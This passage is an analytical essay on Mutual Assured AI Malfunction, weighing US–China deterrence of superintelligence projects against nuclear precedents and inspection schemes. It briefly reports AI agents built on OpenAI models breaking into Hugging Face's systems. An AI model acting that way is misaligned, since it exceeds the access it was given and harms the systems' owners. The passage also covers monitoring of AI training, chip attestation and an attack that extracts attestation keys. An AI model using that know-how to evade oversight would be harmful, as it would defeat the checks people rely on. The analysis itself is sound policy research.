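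The dispute also bears on Hendrycks and Khoja's recommendation to escalate interventions, partly to demonstrate a willingness to go further. A small act of sabotage shows that a government will take a small risk. It shows much less about whether that government would bomb a data centre, because a state that would never do so might still be willing to corrupt a training run. Each more severe intervention is stronger evidence of will than the one before, but it is also more dangerous.

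### What holding back would bring

A threat to attack projects that cross the line also implies a promise to leave other projects alone. Suppose China attacks 80% of the projects that cross the line, but also attacks some that don't, which leaves a restrained United States 50 points worse off. Crossing the line is worth 100 − 70 × 0.8, or 44 points. If the chance of a mistaken attack is 10%, restraint is worth 60 − 50 × 0.1, or 55 points, so the United States holds back. If that chance rises above 32%, restraint is worth less than 44 points and the United States does better to cross, even though China is still just as likely to punish crossing. A government that attacks on weak evidence to look tough can therefore undermine its own threat.

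The restrained state also has to believe that its rival won't use the pause to get ahead. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough about superintelligence to attack American projects, it would probably also offer to limit its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead itself, the United States would probably escalate rather than slow down.

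Washington could offer an assurance of its own, since China has less reason to attack if it doesn't expect the United States to use superintelligence against it. Delaney describes one such assurance, although he doubts Washington would accept it. American developers could instruct their AI never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. China would have to believe that the rule was really in the system and would hold. Normal international pressure could not enforce it once the United States had a decisive advantage.

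Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr object that restraint is worth little to a state, because it loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having it wrecked. In the example, this objection holds if an attack always stops the project and does no other harm, and restraint is worth as little as a wrecked project. Crossing is then worth 100(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of attack, and holding back is worth nothing, so even a 99% chance of attack would not deter the state.

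Changing either assumption weakens the objection. If the attack leaves the state a further 20 points worse off, crossing the red line is worth 100 − 120*p*, and a threat can deter at any *p* above 0.83, even though restraint is still worth nothing. Restraint may also be worth a good deal, because a state that gives up only fully automated research keeps most of its AI. The objection is stronger against the earlier red lines that Abecassis favours, because a state that stopped making chips or gathering computing power would lose much more of its AI industry.

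Hendrycks and Khoja answer instead that the threat would still be useful even if a rival were willing to race regardless of the consequences.

- Threats tied to particular methods, such as automated research, would push the rival towards safer ones.
- The rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave it less for research.
- If it went on hardening the project and refused to negotiate, other states would know that its intentions were hostile.

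The argument about spending depends on how much protection costs. Suppose it costs the United States 10 points and cuts the chance that an attack succeeds from 50% to 30%. With restraint worth 60, the *p* that China needs rises only from 0.57 to 0.60. If the same protection cost 2 points, it would rise to 0.76. If protection is as expensive as Hendrycks and Khoja think, the numbers support their position.

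Hendrycks and Khoja's argument about intentions is weaker. Any government that expects sabotage has reason to protect its AI, whatever it plans to do with it, and so does any company worried about theft. They also concede a good deal in their reply as a whole, because steering or slowing a rival that has decided to race is not the same as persuading it not to race. They add that, in practice, they don't believe a state would race at all costs if it expected such a robust response. But the dispute is about whether states would expect that response.

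National pride can also make a state refuse terms it would otherwise accept. Wildeford and Delaney warn that an American president who negotiated under a Chinese threat might appear to be giving in to blackmail. Delaney notes that Washington could avoid this by saying it is slowing down because of its own safety concerns.

### Delaney's estimates

Delaney bases his 25% on three premises about Chinese and American will, to which he assigns rough probabilities. He gives 70% to the first, that China will expect near-total disempowerment, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power. He expects China to become much more aware of AI, but thinks its establishment may find speculation about decisive advantages hard to accept.

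He puts the chance of damaging Chinese attacks at only 60% because, although the strategic logic seems strong to him, starting such a campaign would be hard psychologically and institutionally. It would be easier if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. If the attacks happened, he puts the chance that the United States would back down at 60% as well, because a determined China could do real damage without nuclear weapons and the United States strongly wants to avoid a major war.

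Delaney describes the premises as "largely independent" and multiplies the three figures. The multiplication doesn't require independence, because he makes each estimate on the assumption that the earlier premises hold. But the last figure, 60%, has to be an estimate of how Washington behaves when China has actually attacked. Those cases may not be typical because, as Delaney says, China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response.

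Suppose Washington is equally likely to be in a yielding mood, in which it backs down 90% of the time, or a defiant one, in which it backs down 30% of the time. China can tell which, and attacks 90% of the time when Washington is yielding and 30% of the time when it is defiant. Both averages are still 60%. But most attacks now come when Washington is yielding, so it backs down after 75% of all attacks, and the overall figure rises from 25% to about 32%. If Delaney had already allowed for this when he chose his last 60%, the overall figure is still 25%.

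His conclusion also changes a little. He first concludes that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone, but by the end his claim is that American AI will be at least six months slower. That delay might not prevent anything.

The first two premises are more useful for judging the threat. Together they imply a 42% chance (0.7 × 0.6) that China will mount attacks that delay the United States by at least six months. In the example, where holding back is worth 60 and being attacked subtracts 20 on top of any loss from delay, a 42% chance of such attacks deters Washington only if the delay cuts the value of superintelligence from 100 to below about 25. A president who shared Delaney's estimates and thought late success would still be worth having would probably go ahead.

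### What the events of 2026 reveal about will

In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. TechRadar claims, without substantiation, that the strikes knocked American military systems offline. A commentary on Defense.info argues that the weakness the strikes exposed also exists in the United States, in greater concentration and only a few miles from the Pentagon. It adds that a commercial data centre that also does military work takes on a legal liability.

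Iran's strikes on an American company's data centres in the Gulf show that a state may attack such buildings even when the owner's home country has nuclear weapons. They are much weaker evidence about the threat in MAIM. Iran was already in a conflict with the United States, so it did not have to decide whether to start one. The data centres were in countries without nuclear weapons, and the attack was not meant to hold back a frontier AI project. A Chinese strike on a data centre in Virginia would differ in all of these respects. The strikes may be more relevant to developers that build in the Gulf, where a rival could hit American computing power without attacking American soil.

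Evidence about American willingness to act comes from *Superpowers and AGI*, a study that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published in August 2026. In it, Jacob Stokes assumes for the sake of the study that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks what each government would then do. He recommends that Washington hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

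Stokes's list of possible attacks on a Chinese project, from sabotage to missile strikes, also comes from the study. Stokes thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", according to *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026).

The study is weak evidence of American resolve. Stokes is a former official who does not speak for the government, and publishing a report takes little effort and risk compared with fighting a war. His recommendation implies that Washington has not yet worked out when it would attack. The study also gives reasons not to attack. It argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, and that the Chinese AI community pursues AGI less single-mindedly than Silicon Valley does. A government that could steal the technology would also have less need to bomb it. If Washington held the exercise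 and followed it with targeting plans and new weapons, China would have somewhat better evidence of resolve, though armed forces plan for many wars that their governments never intend to fight.

The reaction in China suggests that some people there took the idea seriously, even though the American government had never made such a threat. Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". The newspaper stressed CNAS's close ties to the American government, naming the former White House official Kurt Campbell as one of its founders, and warned that such ideas could later become policy.

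The article is less clear about what China would do. It notes that both countries are nuclear powers, says that the meaning of a strike on Chinese data centres "needs no elaboration", and promises that China will not let the plan succeed. This is close to a threat that leaves something to chance, since it raises the possibility of nuclear war without committing China to one. Such a warning is easy to make, so the Party's willingness to let a newspaper print it doesn't reveal what its leaders have decided, or whether they have considered the question at all.

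The article treats the idea of a strike as an outrage and calls for open international cooperation. It doesn't suggest that China should slow its AI work to avoid an attack. This early Chinese response is some evidence against the growing acceptance of sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja expect. It may also slightly weaken China's own threat, because if Beijing bombed an American data centre, it would be doing something that a Party newspaper had already described as terrorism.

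## How does this compare with nuclear deterrence?

No state is known to have held back an AI project because a rival threatened to wreck it, so supporters and critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) both look to nuclear history for evidence. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) discourages states from using nuclear weapons they already have, while bombing a reactor or sabotaging an enrichment plant is meant to stop a state from getting them at all. Despite its name, MAIM is more like these attacks, because it is meant to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds.

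### Why nuclear powers can afford to wait

For most of the 1950s, the superpowers relied mainly on bombers at known airfields, where a surprise attack might have destroyed them. The United States then built a second-strike force, which could survive such an attack and still retaliate. It put missiles in concrete silos and, in November 1960, sent a submarine armed with long-range nuclear missiles on its first patrol. The Soviet Union built similar forces over the following decade.

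Suppose a government would lose 1,000 points if its rival struck first, and nothing if neither side struck. If it could destroy nearly all the rival's weapons by striking first, it would lose only 100 points, so it does better to strike whenever it thinks a rival attack is more than 10% likely. But if the rival has submarines that would survive and retaliate, the government would lose 950 points by striking first, so it should wait unless it thinks an attack is more than 95% likely.

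The rival doesn't need all its submarines to survive, because a single one could destroy dozens of cities. If ten are at sea and an attacker has an independent 90% chance of sinking each one, the attacker will sink all ten only about 35% of the time.

Retaliation also loses little of its force if it comes late. In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. If he had been wrong, Moscow could still have retaliated, because five missiles could not have destroyed the Soviet arsenal.

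Under MAIM, by contrast, a government has to act before its rival's project succeeds. Nuclear powers hide their submarines, which makes a first strike less tempting because neither side can hope to find them all. Hiding an AI project makes an attack more tempting, since a rival that can't find the project may suspect it is nearly finished.

### How the superpowers came to understand each other

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949 without announcing it. American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the explosion, and President Truman announced the test in September, so Soviet leaders then knew that the United States had detected it. Later tests showed the world what the weapons could do but revealed little that a rival could use to disarm the tester. A state that demonstrates a cyberweapon, however, may lose the use of the flaw it exploits.

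Satellites began photographing missile sites in the early 1960s. The photographs let each government estimate how many missiles the other had, and in time each could assume that its rival was doing the same.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed how much both sides still didn't know. American officials considered invading Cuba without knowing that Soviet forces there already had short-range nuclear weapons. Communication was also slow. Washington needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev, and Moscow broadcast its later messages over the radio to save time. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a teleprinter hotline.

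Agreement about defences took longer. In June 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that defences against missiles would only lead each side to build more missiles. Kosygin was indignant, because he thought defending one's people was obviously moral. Yet five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites with no more than 100 interceptors at each. They also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide anything the treaty covered from those satellites, and they set up a commission to handle complaints. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

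Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a precedent for agreeing not to fortify data centres. The treaty shows that rivals can agree to stay vulnerable, even when one of them first finds the idea offensive. But neither side gave up much, because missile defences of the time would have done little against a large attack. AI companies would give up more, since leaving themselves open to sabotage would also leave them open to theft. Rivals in AI may also have less time to reach an agreement. The treaty came 27 years after Hiroshima, while OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

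MAD could also work despite considerable disagreement. Soviet military writers kept discussing how to win a nuclear war, and Kosygin's generals may never have accepted McNamara's theory. But American submarines could have destroyed Soviet cities whatever those writers thought, and Soviet leaders had seen enough tests to know it. Nobody has demonstrated a superintelligence, or an attack that stops one, so the beliefs behind MAIM have much less evidence to support them.

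### MAD and MAIM side by side

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that they think make MAD work: the red line is clear, everyone can see an attack coming, everyone knows who launched it, the victim's forces survive, its retaliation succeeds, nobody is likely to lose control of the weapons, and both sides understand all this. They judge that MAIM lacks a clear red line, visibility, attribution and mutual understanding, and they are unsure about the other three.

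| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Using nuclear weapons | Building superintelligence, or automating the research that leads to it |
| Visibility | Satellites and radar detect missiles within minutes | Outsiders can see buildings and power use but not what the models can do |
| Timing of the response | After the attack, and it can wait | Before the project succeeds |
| Certainty of effect | Surviving weapons would almost certainly destroy cities | Sabotage may stop the project, delay it or fail |
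| Attribution | Usually clear from where the missiles came | Clear for a missile strike, often unclear for sabotage |
| What each side keeps if deterrence fails | Very little | Its cities and nuclear weapons, unless the fight spreads, though the loser may end up at the winner's mercy |

The last row helps explain why the two threats deter to such different degrees. Retaliation under MAD would be so terrible that even a small chance of it can restrain a government. A maiming attack would do far less harm, so it is easier to carry out but gives the developer less to fear.

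A deeper difference, shown in the first row, is that MAD never stopped anyone from building weapons. The United States had about 30,000 nuclear warheads in the late 1960s. An AI version of MAD would let both countries build superintelligence and threaten retaliation if either used it to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues reject this because they expect the first superintelligence to make its owner too strong for anyone to retaliate against. They want to stop countries from finishing superintelligence at all, as governments have tried to do many times with nuclear weapons.

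### The American debate about China's bomb

The American government spent much of 1963 and 1964 considering whether to attack China's nuclear programme. Burr and Richelson (2000) reconstructed the debate from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. They found that President Kennedy and his advisers considered both bombing and covert paramilitary operations, according to a summary by the National Security Archive (2001), the research institute where both men worked.

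In January 1963 Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that the president thought a nuclear-armed China would be "intolerable". In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the Pentagon a list of ways to pressure Beijing. The list looks much like MAIM's escalation ladder, running from diplomacy and propaganda through sabotage, blockades and conventional air strikes to a tactical nuclear weapon. But the Chiefs' acting chairman called open force unrealistic, and warned of retaliation and escalation if the United States acted alone.

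In July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and said nuclear weapons would make China more restrained. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether planes carrying 300 to 500 men to a site as distant as Baotou, in northern China, would be shot down. By December the Joint Chiefs had planned a conventional air attack, but it needed so many flights that they suggested looking into a nuclear attack.

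Robert Johnson, a State Department official, did the most careful work on whether attacking China's nuclear programme was worthwhile. He argued in 1963 that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia, because American weapons could reach China while Chinese weapons could not reach the United States, and because he thought China's leaders were cautious. In April 1964 he estimated that an attack would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years. The United States might not know where all the sites were, and China would probably rebuild underground with better air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

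Johnson weighed the quantities in the earlier rule for preventive attack. Compared with Kennedy, he expected a nuclear-armed China to be less harmful to the United States, and he thought an attack was less likely to prevent that outcome and would have worse consequences.

On 15 September 1964, after Kennedy's death, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and Johnson agreed. They still hoped for Soviet help, but ten days later the Soviet ambassador told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons did not matter against either superpower. Johnson was also running for re-election as the candidate of peace. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

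American intelligence had been partly right. Satellite photographs showed that the test site could be ready within two months, and the State Department publicly predicted a test more than two weeks before it happened. But analysts assumed that the bomb would use plutonium. In August they concluded that China would not have enough plutonium to test that year, because they thought its only plutonium reactor was at Baotou and had started too recently. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which American aircraft had photographed in 1959 and which Robert Johnson had thought China might never be able to complete.

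An attack on the supposed reactor at Baotou could therefore have left the plant that mattered untouched. Analysts knew about that plant but misjudged what it could do. An intelligence agency watching a rival's data centres could easily make the same mistake.

Burr and Richelson think few people would dispute that an attack would have done far more harm than good. Kennedy's worst fears about a nuclear China did not come true, and President Nixon later sought better relations with Beijing. That doesn't prove fears about superintelligence are exaggerated too, because Robert Johnson's argument relied on an enormous American lead in nuclear weapons, and a state facing a rival's superintelligence might have no comparable lead to reassure it.

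The debate also shows why a state planning an attack may not want to threaten one. In September 1964 another official suggested that the secretary of state hint publicly at preventive action. Robert Johnson objected that a warning could help China foil the attack, would make other countries fear war, and would help Beijing justify its bomb.

### Attacks that governments carried out

Governments went ahead with attacks in several later cases. Estimates of the resulting delay vary because nobody knows how fast the programme would have moved without an attack.

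| Attack | Effect on the programme | Cost and response |
|---|---|---|
| Israel bombs Iraq's Osirak reactor, June 1981 | The reactor never operated, but Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium and was close to a bomb by 1991 | Eleven people died, and the UN Security Council condemned Israel |
| Israel bombs a reactor in Syria, September 2007 | Syria did not rebuild it | Syria did not retaliate, and Israel did not officially admit the attack until 2018 |
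| Stuxnet, malicious code discovered in 2010 | Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, and estimates of the delay run from a few months to about two years | The code spread to computers around the world, and Iran built up its own cyber forces |
| Israel and the United States bomb Iranian nuclear sites, June 2025 | An early American assessment put the delay at a few months, and the Pentagon later said one to two years | Twelve days of fighting killed about 30 people in Israel and about 1,000 in Iran |

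Supporters of prevention cite Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor as a success more often than any other attack. French technicians and international inspectors had been able to watch the reactor, but nobody was watching the enrichment programme that followed. By one widely repeated estimate, that programme's staff grew from about 400 to about 7,000. The raid may still have gained time, because enrichment was a slower and harder route to a bomb. Defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, which had nothing to do with Osirak, eventually stopped Iraq.

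Nothing similar followed the attack on Syria. Israel did not discuss the attack publicly, which probably made it easier for Syria's president not to respond. Syria also depended on North Korean help and had fewer scientists of its own than Iraq. An American or Chinese developer would be much better placed than Syria to start again.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet as a model for covertly degrading a rival's training run. Stuxnet changed the speed of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, while showing their operators normal readings. It got into a guarded plant with no internet connection, which is good evidence that a determined state can sabotage a well-protected project. But Iran's engineers at first had no reason to suspect an attack, and they kept replacing machines and enriching uranium.

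The 2025 attack used far more force and left more doubt about what survived. Before the attack, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Afterwards, Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer confirm where the uranium was. A developer could hide a copy of a trained AI model far more easily than Iran could hide that much uranium.

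The attack did not settle the dispute either. At the end of February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger war against Iran, and the Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf followed within days. That war had aims besides stopping the nuclear programme, so it is a poor guide to what prevention alone requires. But a government considering a single limited strike should allow for the chance that it will have to attack again.

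Israel and the United States wanted to keep Iraq and Iran from getting a bomb for as long as possible, so a delay of a few months would do little for them. Delaying American AI development by a few months could erase most of the country's lead, so an attack that would count as a failure against a nuclear programme might be worthwhile against an AI project.

### How often was the target a nuclear power?

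Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every instance they could find, from 1941 to 2000, in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. States were more likely to attack, or to consider it, if the other country had recently fought them, was highly autocratic, or had very different foreign policy interests.

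Fuhrmann and Kreps found little evidence that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers. In a discussion paper on the same data, they conclude that states will accept serious consequences if they think a particular country's bomb would be a major threat to their security. This seems to support Hendrycks and colleagues, who expect great powers to attack AI projects despite the danger.

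The statistics are sound as far as anyone has checked them. FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that another team ran the original code on the original data and got the same estimate for the effect of violent conflict. This shows that the calculation was correct, but not that the pattern holds in new cases or that past conflict causes later attacks.

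The study provides very little evidence about attacks on nuclear powers, because it covers only targets without nuclear weapons. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states have targeted nuclear facilities or materials in such countries. Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that retaliation did not deter attackers therefore applies only to retaliation with bombers, conventional missiles or terrorism.

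Cases outside the study suggest that a country's nuclear programme is much less likely to be attacked once the country has nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union threatened China's programme in August 1969, during fighting on their border, but did not attack it. China had by then had the bomb for nearly five years. Burr and Richelson describe a 1965 proposal by American naval officials to sink China's first missile submarine on its maiden voyage, which was never carried out. The United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994. It has not bombed the programme since North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, even though the arsenal has grown to dozens of weapons.

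Nuclear weapons don't fully protect a country from attack, at least in wartime. Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's reactor at Dimona during the 1991 war, although Israel was widely believed to have nuclear weapons. Ukrainian drones hit Russian nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025. In both cases the countries were already fighting, whereas China would be starting the fighting if it attacked an American AI project in peacetime.

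Covert sabotage may cross it more easily. In 2017 the New York Times reported that President Obama had ordered cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme. Many of the missiles failed, but the reporters could not establish how many failures were due to sabotage rather than bad engineering. If the report is right, the United States sabotaged a nuclear power's weapons programme in peacetime without starting a war. This is probably the best precedent for the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder. But later in 2017 North Korea still tested a missile able to reach the United States.

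None of these precedents involved mutual deterrence. The attackers were usually stronger than their targets and had little reason to fear an attack on their own nuclear programmes. MAIM requires two great powers that can each wreck the other's project and that each hold back because their own project is vulnerable. History has no example of such an arrangement, and Fuhrmann and Kreps's findings give some reason to expect the threat to be lopsided. If states are more willing to attack autocracies, a Chinese project is in more danger from the United States than an American project is from China.

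### Which objections survive

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which didn't depend on forces that could survive a first strike. They add that MAD has worked even though events strained its assumptions.

This answers part of the criticism. A saboteur doesn't need a second-strike force to ruin a training run. The threat also doesn't depend on attribution, although a victim might still retaliate against the wrong country. Wildeford and Delaney also list the danger of losing control of AI, but that is as much a reason to want MAIM as an objection to it.

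The objections about visibility and effectiveness are stronger when prevention is compared with nuclear deterrence. To retaliate, a government needs to know only that bombs have fallen, but to prevent a weapon it has to know how close a rival is to finishing one. American analysts got this wrong in 1964. Retaliation also works even if only a small share of the warheads get through, while prevention can fail if one site or one copy of a model survives.

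If MAIM adds to MAD rather than replacing it, as Hendrycks and colleagues say, then the target's nuclear weapons may protect an American or Chinese project from the attack that MAIM threatens.

The objection about mutual understanding also still applies. Stuxnet could not deter operators who had never heard of it, even though it could damage their centrifuges. Hendrycks and Khoja switch the comparison from MAD to Iran, which replaces a case where deterrence seems to have worked with one that ended in attacks.

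Deterrence had a mixed record with Iran before those attacks. Through years of threats, sabotage and assassinations, Iran enriched uranium well beyond any ordinary civilian need. But in March 2025 American intelligence judged that it was not building a bomb. The threat of attack may have helped keep Iran from finishing a weapon, though it did not keep it from getting close. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed it anyway. Other governments could reasonably conclude that stopping short of a bomb had done Iran little good, and that North Korea had been wiser to build one.

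## Can talks, inspections or resilience replace the threat?

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, although international inspectors had been visiting the plants for years. Any government thinking of opening its AI data centres to a rival will know that inspections did not prevent that attack. Even so, inspections could provide some of the knowledge that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires and governments lack, and talks could provide a little more. Stronger defences would instead make ignorance less dangerous.

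### What inspectors would have to prove

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through a deliberately demanding example in which the United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run above a certain size, and to let the other side monitor it. Each gets warning of what the other is doing, and neither has to stop or slow down. Laboratories and data-centre operators keep records that are hard to alter. A joint technical body compares these records with lists of chips and asks for a visit if something doesn't match.

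Inspectors enforcing a wider agreement that also banned automated research would have to check several claims, and some methods for checking them are much further developed than others.

| What a country claims | How an inspector could check | State of the method in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| These chips are genuine and are where we say | Visits, serial numbers and signed reports from the chips | Some commercial chips can already sign reports |
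| They did only the work in our records | Re-running samples of the recorded work | Research proposals and laboratory trials |
| That work was not automated AI research | Examining the programs and what they produced | No accepted method that also keeps the programs secret |
| We have no other chips | Purchase records, power use and spying | Nobody can prove it, only make it more likely |

Nvidia's recent data-centre chips contain a secret key, which they use to sign a statement that they are genuine and running approved basic software. Nvidia built this system to reassure customers who rent computers from strangers, and the signed statement reveals little about what a customer's program is doing. The system is also less secure against someone who owns the data centre. In October 2025 academic researchers demonstrated an attack, TEE.fail, that used cheap equipment attached to a server's memory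 to extract keys that such systems rely on, and a government hiding a project would have far better equipment.

Checking the work itself is harder. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could then re-run a short stretch of the recorded training and see whether it leads from one snapshot to the next. They would need to check only a small sample of chips. If a country secretly diverts 1% of its declared chips to a forbidden run, a random check of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the country has one million chips or ten million. But the sample can't include chips the country never declared.

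No rival governments are known to have tried any of this on each other's frontier data centres. Daley's agreement covers training, but automated research consists largely of running models that a company has already trained, so a company could comply fully and still cross the line that Hendrycks and colleagues would draw.

### Three inspections or seven

Arms control negotiators have faced a similar problem. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect many underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and the United States asked for seven.

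Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. Suppose instruments recorded 100 ambiguous tremors a year, and one was a secret test. Three random visits would have a 3% chance of finding it and seven a 7% chance, so neither number would reassure anyone. If better instruments cut the ambiguous tremors to ten, the chances would rise to 30% and 70%. On these invented figures, improving the instruments would raise the chance of finding the test far more than increasing the visits from three to seven.

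The two governments did not even agree on what the Americans had offered. Khrushchev believed an American negotiator had told a Soviet colleague that two to four visits would be enough. Kennedy replied that the negotiator had mentioned only eight to ten. Khrushchev had used political capital at home to make an offer he thought the Americans had already accepted, and he was unwilling to raise it. He also suspected that the visits were a cover for espionage.

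The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where outsiders could detect them without visiting. It left out underground tests, which both countries continued for more than 25 years. A similar AI agreement would cover new data centres and large chip purchases, which outsiders can see, but not what the chips are running.

### How openness can invite an attack

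The Soviet worry about espionage is an example of a general problem. Daley summarises Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is so rare. They argue that a state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access is enough for the inspecting side and safe enough for the other.

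MAIM makes this problem worse, because inspectors visit the same sites that their government may attack. In the starting case for the earlier rule on preventive attack, Washington would lose 100 points if a rival succeeded and 15 points if it attacked. If Washington thinks a Chinese project has a 25% chance of success and an attack has a 50% chance of stopping it, attacking would reduce its expected loss from the project by 0.5 × 0.25 × 100, or 12.5 points. That is less than the 15 points it would lose by attacking, so Washington holds back.

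China then admits inspectors. Their findings mildly reassure Washington, which lowers its estimate from 25% to 20%. But the inspectors also learn where the cooling plant is and which building matters, so an attack now has an 80% chance of working. The attack is worth 0.8 × 0.2 × 100, or 16 points, which is enough for Washington to attack even though it fears the project less than before. China would have avoided the attack only if the inspection had lowered Washington's estimate below about 19%.

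Daley argues that AI tools would make it easier both to detect cheating and to extract secrets from the same records, so better technology doesn't automatically help. A record of a data centre's power use, for example, might show that no giant training run took place, but with good enough analysis it might also show how long the company's runs last and how often they fail. Limiting the records would leave more doubt about cheating, which domestic opponents of the agreement could use to demand more access. Daley prefers hardware that proves how much it was used without revealing how the training worked, though a rival would have to trust the hardware.

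Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, think AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so closely mixed that monitoring one would expose the other. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would join to win government customers and avoid losing markets. This might help a government identify an AI weapon, but it would do little to reveal automated research, which a company could carry out on ordinary civilian hardware.

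### Which comes first, the threat or the inspection?

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of attack to give states the leverage to demand inspections. In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis objects that this is circular, because a government can't convincingly threaten to attack when a rival crosses a red line unless it can detect the crossing, and it needs the inspections to do that. To avoid this problem, he says, the government would have to threaten more visible targets, such as harmless AI projects or ones unrelated to AI. He considers such blackmail unprecedented, expects states to resist it, and warns that a government that won inspections this way would have to examine them very carefully before trusting the results.

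Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to come first and give states a reason to accept verification. A threat can do this even if the state making it knows little about its rival's project. Suppose China's project is far behind, and China would lose 30 points if attacked and 10 points in lost secrets if it admitted inspectors. If Washington sees a 40% chance that the project is far ahead, it will attack, so China is better off admitting inspectors, provided it expects a clean report to prevent the attack. If Washington puts the chance at 25%, it will not attack even without inspections, so China would lose 10 points by admitting inspectors and gain nothing.

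The threat can therefore produce inspections, but only when a government is frightened enough to attack a project it thinks is probably harmless. The two sides would then have little time to agree on procedures, which took the superpowers years when they had no such deadline.

Iran's case offers some evidence for both views. Iran accepted unusually thorough inspections in 2015, after years of sanctions, sabotage and talk of air strikes, which is roughly the sequence Hendrycks and Khoja expect. But much of the pressure came from sanctions on its oil and banks rather than threats to its centrifuges, which is closer to the broader coercion Abecassis describes. The arrangement also didn't last, as the United States left the agreement in 2018 and Iran later restricted the inspectors' access.

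### The US–China dialogue

Washington and Beijing have started with a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents, which are much less ambitious than inspections. The White House announced both on 25 September 2026, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews, quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical apart from the names. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and expected the next exchange "by" November, while China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and expected it "in" November.

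Trump prefers to call all AI, including chatbots, "super intelligence". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese statement used only "AI". Despite the American term, the announcement does not commit the two countries to discuss superintelligence in the sense that matters to MAIM, let alone a red line.

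The leaders also differed in emphasis. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and said China felt the same, while Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the announcement left open when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it and what each side would tell the other.

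In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, American experts suggested which incidents the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. In July, hundreds of agents built with OpenAI's models had done this to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former American official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

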